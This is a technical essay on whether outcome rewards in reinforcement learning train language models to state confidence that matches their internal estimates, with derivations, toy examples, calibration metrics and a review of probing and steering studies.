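# Whether reinforcement learning trains language models to report their internal estimates

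## Outcome rewards, internal estimates and stated confidence

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training a large language model. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Often the score depends only on the result, such as whether the final answer matches the reference or the program passes its tests. This kind of score is called an *outcome reward*.

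A model's activations may contain an *internal estimate* of the model's own situation, chiefly its chance of success. This estimate can determine whether the model answers, checks its work or gives up. The model can also write a *stated estimate*, or report, such as "I am 70% sure", which people and other programs rely on. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some systems route answers by their stated confidence, so a confident error passes through the filters meant to catch it.

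Arguably, an outcome reward does not train a model to make its stated confidence match its internal estimate. The reward favors a good internal estimate, because good decisions depend on one, but it does not reward an accurate report of that estimate. How far this argument holds depends on how the training works and where in the text the report appears.

### What each training stage rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous quantity of text and each update raises the probability it gives to the actual next token. The resulting base model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same next-token objective to pairs of prompts and good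 responses. If those responses contain phrases like "I'm fairly sure", the model learns to imitate them, whether or not they match its own chance of being right.

Preference training rewards responses that a judge prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to get higher scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes less compute, trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. In both methods, the judge evaluates the whole response, including any confidence expressed in it, so a preference reward is not purely an outcome reward.

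The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a fixed rule-based checker replaces the reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident correct answer, and treats an abstention like an error.

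Two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, follow this order, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Lambert reports that Tülu 3 used roughly a million examples for fine-tuning, a million preference pairs and only ten thousand prompts for RLVR. Practice varies, however. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference training when the tasks are checkable. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning and then distill them into one. *What Broke & Why* also points out that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", which applies to a model's reports as much as to its answers.

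### How a reward changes the weights

Suppose the model writes one complete response to a prompt, a *rollout*, and the checker returns a reward R. Training tries to raise the average reward J over all the rollouts the model might produce, weighting each rollout y by its probability π(y). The checker is a black box with no gradient to follow. But the probability of the text does have one, and since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient of the average reward equals the average of R times ∇log π(y). That is something one can estimate by sampling. The log-probability of a rollout is also just the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the policy gradient:

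∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, aₜ for the token at position t, and sₜ for the prompt plus everything before that token. The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the token more likely. Aₜ is the *advantage*: how much better or worse than expected things turned out. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. (*DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows that supervised fine-tuning fits the same general form, with the number 1 in place of the advantage.)

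"Than expected" implies a *baseline*, which training subtracts from the reward. Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average update unchanged if b does not depend on which token the model draws at a given position. The average contribution of b is b times Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s), which is b times the gradient of Σ π(a | s). That gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. A well-chosen b also makes individual updates much less noisy.

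*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples many answers to each question (64 in that work) and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. If six of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards give no training signal for that question.

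With an outcome reward, GRPO gives this one number to every token in the rollout. The decisive step of a proof, a stray comma and a closing "I am 90% sure" all get +0.58. A single update therefore changes the model's stated confidence, but these changes may or may not add up to a consistent shift over many rollouts. Practical versions of GRPO also limit how far one update can shift a token's probability. Some add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, although Lambert reports that many reasoning set-ups now leave it out.

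### Value, and what people mean by confidence

The *value* of a partial response is the expected final reward if the model continues from there with its current behavior. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, value is the chance of ending up correct. It might start at 0.3, rise to 0.8 when the model finds the key step, and finish at 1 or 0. Value is a property of the model and the text so far, whether or not anything inside the model represents it. One can measure it by restarting the model many times from the same point and calculating the fraction of correct answers.

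Three different things can approximate this quantity, and it is easy to run them together.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), computes the advantages using a *critic*, a network trained alongside the model to predict value at each token. The critic is typically a separate copy of the model with its own weights, so an accurate critic does not show that the model itself has an estimate. A model trained with GRPO, which has no critic, may still have an estimate.

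A *probe* is a small classifier or predictor that researchers fit to a model's activations. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) train a two-layer network to predict the eventual reward from the activations at one layer, then read its output before the model has written any of its answer. They report that the probe succeeds using under 1% of the coordinates. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but further evidence is needed to show that the model uses it.

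A *stated estimate* is a string of tokens, "70%", which the model samples like any other text.

Some papers also use "confidence" for other quantities. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists the probability of the generated tokens and the agreement among repeated samples alongside verbal statements. Token probability is a particularly unreliable measure of confidence, because a correct answer that can be worded in many ways may be improbable in any one wording.

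### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model's stated confidence can be accurate in two senses. *Calibration* means that the stated percentages match how often the answers are right, so that seven in ten answers marked 70% are correct. It is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. *Discrimination* means that right answers get higher stated confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC. If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half.

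Suppose three models give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, but with different stated confidence. The first gives 60% for every answer. The second gives 80% for five answers, four of them right, and 40% for the other five, two of them right. The third gives 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
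| 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 99% or 98% | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The constant 60% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also warn about this case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The third model's numbers perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but anyone who took them literally would be badly misled.

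The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. It rewards both calibration and resolution, which is how well the stated probabilities separate easy cases from hard ones. The score equals the calibration error minus the resolution plus the unavoidable uncertainty of the task. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.24, and the second model has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.04, so its score is 0.20.

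In practice, verbal confidence can come close to the constant forecaster. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared recalibrated verbal confidence with agreement among sampled answers on 842 questions. Verbal confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution, because it clustered near the average accuracy. Lower stated probabilities are not necessarily more useful either. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 180 of its 237 wrong answers on medical questions, while a system named Jev did so for 48 of its 346. Jev's lower probabilities still did not let a user accept more answers at a given accuracy.

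### A model with two states

In a toy case, the model is in one of two internal states on each question. Its answer has a 90% chance of being right in the *high* state and a 30% chance in the *low* state. It can answer or abstain, and it can state its confidence as "90%" or "30%".

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Answering earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the high state and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 in the low state. The best policy is to answer in the high state and abstain in the low one, which is possible only if something inside the model distinguishes the two states. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, the model should answer when its chance of success exceeds λ/(1+λ). With a penalty of 0.25, the threshold falls to 20%,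 so the model should answer in both states. With no penalty, it should always answer, regardless of its internal estimate.

Language models can learn to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. He et al. put the required accuracy in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from roughly 68% to 81%. That falls short of 90%, but the model's choice to answer or abstain clearly tracked its chance of success, and it never had to state a number.

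Suppose a model answers every question and states its confidence, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Half the questions put the model in a state where it is right 90% of the time, and the other half in a state where it is right 30% of the time. If it reports the number that fits its state, its Brier score is 0.15 (lower is better). If it always reports 90%, the score is 0.33, and if it swaps the two numbers, the score is 0.51. The average reward is 0.6 in all three cases, as long as the answers stay the same.

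Outside the toy example, models sometimes make choices that don't match their stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and, separately, let them answer or pass, scoring +1 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. Under the threshold rule, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 67%. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

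### Where the report stands

Whether an outcome reward can train the report depends on its place in the text.

In a training rollout, the model may state its confidence after its answer. For example, it reasons, answers, and then writes "90%". Damani and colleagues use this layout, but they add a reward for the number. If the reward depends only on correctness, the number can't affect it because the model has already answered. The average gradient on the number is then provably zero, although each single rollout slightly changes how likely the model is to state that number.

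A model may state its confidence in its reasoning, before it answers. If it writes "I'm only 30% sure of this step", those words influence everything it generates afterward, and it may go back, find the error and earn the reward. Because the statement can affect the outcome, outcome rewards can shape it, but they favor whatever wording leads to better answers. Some methods, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), use confidence that the model states both in its reasoning and with its answer.

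The report may also come *in a conversation outside that training*, when a user asks "how sure are you?" No reward scores this exchange, so training can change the report only through weights it altered for other reasons. For example, Damani and colleagues trained one comparison model on correctness alone, without a confidence field, and asked it for a number only at evaluation. On a question-answering test it was right 63% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.37, the same figures one would get by writing "100%" under every answer. Training had raised accuracy from about 40% to 63%, but the report was about as uninformative as the base model's, which had an AUROC of 0.54.

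## Why a reward for correct answers does not train the stated confidence

Suppose the model has to pick one of several options, such as "answer" or "abstain", or "90%" or "30%". It gives each option i a score ηᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities πᵢ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If option i earns uᵢ on average, the model's average reward is J = Σ πᵢuᵢ. Raising one score makes that option likelier and all the others less likely, and the effect on the average reward is

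∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

So the gradient on an option is its probability times the amount by which its expected reward uᵢ exceeds the average J. Wang, Luo and colleagues derive this formula for a reward that scores the stated confidence, so that some numbers get more reward than others. If the reward depends only on correctness and the model states its confidence after answering, every number gets the same reward. Then uᵢ equals J for every number the model could state, and the gradient on each is zero.

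### The toy case again

In the two-state model from earlier, answering is worth 0.8 in the high state and −0.4 in the low state, and abstaining is worth 0. If the model starts with even odds on every choice, the gradients are:

| State | Option | Expected reward | Average over the options | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| High | Abstain | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Low | Answer | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
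| Low | Abstain | 0 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| High, after answering | "90%" or "30%" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Low, after answering | "90%" or "30%" | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

One step of size 1 raises the chance of answering from 50% to about 60% in the high state and lowers it to about 45% in the low state. With more steps, the model ends up answering in the high state and abstaining in the low state, but its reports stay at even odds in both.

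This assumes that the model can tell the states apart. If it can't, it has a single score for answering, and the gradient on that score is the average of +0.2 and −0.1, which is +0.05. So it learns to answer every question and earns 0.2 per question, while a model that distinguishes the states earns 0.4. Having an internal estimate therefore increases the reward by 0.2 per question, but reporting it accurately doesn't increase the reward any further.

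The reward also trains the internal estimate only to be accurate enough for choosing whether to answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than not answering when the chance of success is above 50%, so internal estimates of 0.51 and 0.49 would lead to the same choices as 0.9 and 0.3. A model that reported such estimates faithfully would still be badly calibrated.

### The proof for any network

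A real model computes its scores for every option in every situation from the same billions of weights, but the gradient on the report is still zero on average.

Let h be everything that comes before the report: the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Let q be the report. The reward R depends only on the answer, which h already contains, so R is the same whatever q turns out to be. Given h, the report's average contribution to the policy gradient is

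Σ π(q | h) · R · ∇log π(q | h) = R · Σ ∇π(q | h) = R · ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible reports. R comes out of the sum because it doesn't vary with q, and the rest vanishes for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The argument works for a report of several tokens too, because it applies to each token in turn. As far as the report's tokens are concerned, the correctness reward is just another baseline.

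OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization in its Spinning Up course, proves the general result, which it calls the expected grad-log-prob lemma. The chapter uses the lemma to show that training shouldn't reinforce an action for rewards that came before it, because the terms for those rewards have zero mean and only add noise. It recommends dropping these terms, but GRPO keeps them because it uses a single advantage for each rollout.

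The proof requires that the report can't change the score. It allows the reward to arrive after the report, which is the usual order, since the checker usually runs after the model has finished writing. But if the report comes in the middle of the reasoning, h doesn't yet contain the answer, so R can't be factored out of the sum. OpenAI's *Extra Material* covers both cases and shows that the lemma fails when an action can influence the reward.

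GRPO's group statistics don't train the stated confidence either. If the rewards depend only on correctness, the group's mean and standard deviation are fixed once the model has written its answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues write that the correctness term "contributes zero gradient" to the choice of confidence. They add that counting an answer's own reward in the group mean scales the expected gradient by (G−1)/G, or 7/8 in a group of eight, so a zero gradient stays zero.

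### Reports that tend to accompany right answers

Rewarding correct answers does not reinforce good confidence reports, even when those reports are associated with correct answers. Suppose the toy model answers every question, half of them in each state, and says "90%" on 80% of high-state questions and 20% of low-state ones. Then "90%" follows 65% of its right answers and only 27.5% of its wrong ones.

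A reward for correct answers does not, on average, change the stated confidence. In the high state, drawing "90%" moves the score of "90%" by 0.2 times the advantage, and drawing "30%" moves it by −0.8 times the advantage. The first move is four times as common and a quarter of the size, so the two cancel on average. The same happens in the low state with the numbers reversed. The moves cancel separately after every answer, so it doesn't matter how the states share weights. If a model starts with accurate reports and something else disturbs them, the correctness reward won't restore them.

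Fan and colleagues write that a correctness reward is "indifferent to the model's confidence", so nothing in the objective reduces confident errors. They cite Damani and colleagues, who make a stronger claim about what the model chooses to answer, arguing that the binary reward encourages "overconfident guessing". If the reward is only indifferent, it puts no pressure on the stated number in either direction, so a trained model that says "95%" after everything must have got the habit from something else, and often had it before training began. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled three models before any of their reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

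A reward for correct answers does change the probability the model gives to its *answer*. Suppose the evidence gives answer X a 60% chance of being right and answer Y a 40% chance. When the model picks each answer half the time, the gradient on X is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.05, and it stays positive until the model picks X every time, even though X has only a 60% chance of being right. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that assigns probabilities to a set of options, says that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". The reward therefore distorts the answer's probability as a measure of confidence, but it does not affect a number stated afterward.

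### Does the reward even train the estimate?

The other half of the argument says that outcome rewards favor a good internal estimate. This also depends on the reward.

The simplest RLVR reward gives 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. The expected reward for answering is then 0.9 in the toy model's high state and 0.3 in its low state. If the model starts out equally likely to answer or abstain, the gradients on answering are +0.225 and +0.075, so it learns to answer in both states. Whenever a wrong answer earns at least as much reward as abstaining, answering is never worse than abstaining, however small the chance of success, so the choice to answer need not depend on the estimate.

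But a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness can still train other choices to depend on the model's state. Suppose the toy model has drafted an answer and can either keep it or start again, and a fresh attempt succeeds half the time. Keeping the draft has an expected reward of 0.9 in the high state and 0.3 in the low state, compared with 0.5 for starting again. If the model is initially equally likely to do either, the gradients on keeping the draft are +0.1 in the high state and −0.05 in the low state, so training favors keeping it in the high state and starting again in the low state. A model that did this would be right 70% of the time, compared with 60% if it always kept its draft.

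Length limits create similar choices. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. About 30% of its responses hit the limit and had no answer to check. Such a model could gain from judging when its work is good enough to submit.

The first half of the argument therefore holds when the best action depends on the chance of success. This is the case when the reward penalizes wrong answers or when the model must decide when to stop or start over, but not under the simplest answer-or-abstain reward.

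### Noise that sticks

Individual updates can still change the stated confidence, even though their average effect is zero. In the earlier group of eight answers, the six right answers each had an advantage of +0.58 and the two wrong answers each had −1.73. If every report is a coin flip between "90%" and "30%", the average push on "90%" across the group has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.18. Over many such training steps, the report's scores drift in a random walk.

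The walk slows down near the extremes. The variance of each push is proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at even odds but about 0.01 when one wording has a probability of 99%. At 99%, the other wording appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. A phrase that reaches that probability by chance will probably stay dominant for a long time.

A correctness reward is the same for every correct solution to a problem, just as it is the same whatever confidence the model states. In a small simulated task in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026), three correct outputs began equally likely, and GRPO amplified whichever one happened to appear more often until it dominated. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that GRPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting model eventually collapses onto a single option, even if several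 are equally good.

The analogy with reports is imperfect because correct solutions compete with incorrect ones and so have an above-average expected reward. By the formula πᵢ(uᵢ − J), the most common correct solution is reinforced most. Reports written after a fixed answer all have the same expected reward, so their probabilities change only through the random walk. This can entrench a phrase, but it is weaker than the reinforcement of correct solutions and has no preferred direction.

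### Format, length and staying close to the starting model

Real training often rewards more than correctness, and some of the extra terms act directly on the report.

A format reward gives the model a bonus for writing its confidence in a form that a program can read. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and that, after answering, the model writes "90%" 60% of the time, "30%" 20% of the time and something unreadable the remaining 20%. The average bonus is then 0.4, and the gradients are +0.06 on "90%", +0.02 on "30%" and −0.08 on the unreadable text. Both numbers get the same bonus, but the more common one gains three times as fast. Lochab and colleagues describe this effect, and here it does apply to reports. It stops once the model always writes a readable number, but by then "90%" is even more common relative to "30%" than it was at the start.

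A penalty for drifting from the starting model pulls the trained model's stated confidence back toward the starting model's. This helps preserve the starting model's stated confidence, whether it was accurate or was "95%" for every answer. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues used such a penalty.

Penalties for length favor short reports. GRPO can also have a subtler length effect, because a common version divides each rollout's update by its number of tokens. Training then slightly favors short reports after right answers, because their positive updates are larger, and long reports after wrong answers, because their negative updates are smaller. The effect is negligible for a two-token number at the end of a thousand tokens of reasoning, but it might not be for a long paragraph of caveats. The length of the caveats could even come to carry some information about correctness,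 though the number itself would be no more accurate.

### When the sampler differs from the model

The proof assumes that the model draws its reports from the same probabilities that training adjusts. This is often false in practice, because many systems sample only from the most likely tokens to avoid odd outputs. Fan and colleagues, for instance, sampled from the top 50 at each position.

Suppose the model gives "90%" a probability of 0.70, "80%" 0.27 and "30%" 0.03, treating each number as one token. A sampler that keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens with a total probability of at least 0.95 will never draw "30%". It will draw "90%" with a probability of about 0.72 and "80%" with about 0.28. The average push on each token's score is the advantage times the sampler's probability minus the model's. With an advantage of +1, the push is about +0.02 on "90%", +0.01 on "80%" and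 −0.03 on "30%".

Right answers therefore make the common reports more common. Wrong answers have negative advantages, so they make the common reports less common and raise the probability of "30%", even though it was never sampled. This increase depends on which number happened to go unsampled, so it does not show that the model is learning to be modest after mistakes. If the rare report had been "100%", wrong answers would have raised that instead.

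Wang, Steeves and Liu prove more generally that when a sampler favors likely tokens, a constant positive advantage concentrates the model's choices and a constant negative one spreads them out. They confirmed this on their 2-billion-parameter model, where the effect was clear under truncated sampling and indistinguishable from zero under exact sampling. They measured the effect over all tokens, not just those that state confidence.

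A standard correction reweights each token by the ratio of the model's probability to the sampler's. In the reported experiments, this left 98% of the drift in place. The ratio in the toy example is 0.97 for both "90%" and "80%", so the correction shrinks every update by 3% without removing the drift. Computing the model's probabilities over only the tokens that the sampler could have drawn does work.

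### Using the same rollouts more than once

Generating rollouts uses a lot of compute, so many systems update the model several times on each batch. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the reports. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by an *importance ratio*, its probability under the current model divided by its probability when sampled. It also clips this ratio, typically at 20% above or below 1, so that a token whose ratio is past a limit stops contributing to updates that would move the ratio further.

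Reusing the same few sampled reports for several steps can magnify chance movements. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the ratio adds to this by giving larger updates to tokens that have already become more likely. With clipping, the cancellation in the proof no longer holds. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyzes advantages whose sign is random and finds that the expected gradient is zero inside the clipping range but can be nonzero outside it, where it points back toward the range. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that even under random rewards, the lower clip makes the model's choices more varied and the upper clip makes them less varied.

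A reward for correct answers acts much like a random reward on the tokens that state the model's confidence, because it does not depend on which confidence the model states. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews a dispute about why some Qwen-Math models scored much higher on a mathematics benchmark after training on random rewards. One explanation is that the upper clip, which limits how much a token's probability can rise, favors tokens that are already likely. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.70 can rise to 0.84, while one of 0.03 can rise only to 0.036. Another explanation is that the models had seen the benchmark before, and training brought out memorized solutions. Under either explanation, rewards that carry no information about a choice can still change how a model makes it, but there is no reason to expect the change to make stated confidence more accurate.

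### Why reports change anyway

The largest gap in the proof is that it covers only the gradient from the report's own tokens. The reasoning and answer tokens have gradients as well, generally nonzero ones, and they move the same weights. If g is the gradient from those other tokens and α is the step size, the log-probability of a report q changes by roughly

Δ log π(q | h) ≈ α · g · ∇log π(q | h)

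where the second dot is the inner product of the two gradients. This is zero only if they are perpendicular, and nothing guarantees that. The text before the report changes too: a model that learns to reason differently will be stating its confidence about different work.

Three studies measured models' stated confidence before and after training with a reward for correct answers. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which is the highest average confidence the model could have stated. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, as these models mostly were, the sum is roughly the average it stated.

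| Study and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 0.44 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.76 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, mathematics | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, general reasoning | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
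| Damani and colleagues, question answering | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |

In the first row, the calibration error fell by more than half because the model's accuracy rose closer to its average stated confidence, which was probably about 91% both before and after training. Elsewhere, the implied average confidence rose in three cases and fell in one, as one might expect if a reward for correct answers has no consistent effect on stated confidence.

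The AUROC figures, which measure how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, are harder to dismiss. In mathematics, Fan and colleagues found that AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.78, though it varied a good deal between training runs. A model that kept saying "about 90%" would not have improved like that, so its reports did become more informative, even though the reward never scored them. In the other two studies AUROC hardly improved or got worse, so a correctness reward does not reliably produce this improvement.

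Training can still affect the report in several ways. The model may state its estimate while it is still reasoning, when the words can affect the answer. Updates that change the answer may also change the report, because both depend on the same weights. A better internal estimate may produce better reports through a link between states and words that the model learned in pretraining. Developers can also reward the report itself, using a scoring rule or human raters. A person or another program may also act on the report, so that the outcome depends on what the model said.

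## What models estimate internally and what they say

Several of these routes can work only if the model has an internal estimate. Theory gives some reason to expect one in any model that performs well.

### What good behavior implies about value

Suppose training rewards a model for success and adds a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a temperature τ setting the size of the bonus. Let Q(s, a) be the total the model can expect if it picks option a in situation s, and V(s) the total it can expect before picking. The best policy under these terms, known as the soft-optimal policy, satisfies

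log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

The probabilities of a good policy therefore contain information about value. Xu and colleagues take this as a reason to look for value in a capable model's activations, not as proof that it is there.

Under this relation, if every option's Q in a situation rises by the same amount, V rises by that amount too, and the policy stays the same. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways, which succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy question and 20% and 10% of the time on a hard one. With τ = 0.1, the model picks the better opening 73% of the time on both questions, even though it gets the easy question right on 87% of its attempts and the hard one on 17%.

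The choices do contain information about how value *changes*. In text generation, each token leads to exactly one next situation, so if the only reward comes at the end, Q(s, a) equals the V of that next situation. The relation becomes τ log π(a | s) = V(next) − V(s). A soft-optimal model has to distinguish steps that help from steps that hurt, but it can do that without representing how likely it is to succeed overall.

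The overall level matters when some option has a payoff that doesn't depend on the question's difficulty. If the model in the example could also abstain for a guaranteed payoff of 0.5, it would abstain about 1% of the time on the easy question and 94% of the time on the hard one. An outcome reward also favors an internal estimate when there is an option like this.

### Probes for success

Behavior alone can't settle whether a model represents its chance of success, so researchers look for the estimate in its activations. Xu and colleagues train a probe to predict reward, moving its prediction at each token toward its prediction at the next one and its last prediction toward the actual reward. They then remove the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, and find that it needs under 1% of the coordinates, which they call "value neurons".

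The predictions are only moderately good. Across four models and two benchmarks, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.67 before the model had written anything, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question. On the smallest model, question length predicted better than the probe on both benchmarks. The AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8 at the end of a response, on another set of mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict large changes in value from one paragraph to the next. Averaged across the layers of one model, the correlation between its predictions and the measured changes was 0.28.

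To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR needs its value neurons, researchers set the top 1% to zero in a single layer and ran the model on MATH500 mathematics problems. They repeated this for layers 2 to 5 and compared the results with those from zeroing other sets of coordinates.

| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Top 1% from the value probe | 20.3% |
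| Random 1% | 74.6% |
| Top 1% from a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| 1% with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| 1% chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 also hurt two other reasoning benchmarks but hardly affected two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, not conclusive causal evidence. Probes trained on different rollouts might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing the largest activations directly in layer 2 left accuracy at 76.0%, which is some evidence that the harm doesn't come simply from removing large activations.

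The drop also seems too large to be explained by the loss of an estimate alone. A model that lost only its estimate of how well it was doing would presumably check its work at the wrong moments or stop too early. In layer 5, accuracy fell to 1.2%, which looks more like damage to the reasoning itself. The coordinates may well carry value information along with much else that the model needs. The experiment measured only accuracy, not whether the model became worse at deciding when to check, restart or abstain.

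### The model's own difficulty and everyone else's

A probe that predicts success might only be detecting that a question is hard. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) separated a model's own chance of success from difficulty for people. They used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores based on student results, and sampled up to 50 answers per problem to measure each model's success rate. They then fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of the prompt.

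For two Qwen2.5-Math models, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the model's own success rate, compared with 0.47 for a predictor based on the words in the question. Probes for human difficulty reached 0.85 and 0.87, so how hard people find a problem is easier to predict from these activations than how likely the model is to solve it. A model's stated confidence could depend on either. If it depended on human difficulty, it would look reasonable but carry little information about the model itself.

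The two do come apart. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort, and at each level the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did. With more reasoning, however, success became harder to predict in advance:

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, words in the question |
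|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

A nonlinear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe misses. But on the competition problems, a nonlinear probe for the success rate did much worse than a linear one at high effort. Another possibility is that with long reasoning, more of the outcome depends on what the model writes along the way, in which case an estimate would have to form during the reasoning. In line with this, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes fitted after the solution have lower calibration error than probes fitted before it across most of the network.

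### Whether the estimate guides action

To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's decisions change.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied when models choose to abstain in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first gave models 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions with no way to abstain, and recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. The models abstained more when that earlier probability was low, and this effect was roughly ten times as large as the effects of factors such as the question's content or how easy it was to look up relevant text.

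The causal test used 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it barely did. Subtracting the average activations on the second group from those on the first gave a vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

This is good evidence that an internal state resembling confidence controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the state is an estimate of being right. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the vector may partly encode an inclination to abstain. Changing that inclination would change abstention even if it didn't depend on an estimate of success. In their mediation analysis, they found that the vector works mainly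 by moving probability from abstaining to the answers, not by changing the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But moving probability away from abstaining is close to reducing the inclination to abstain.

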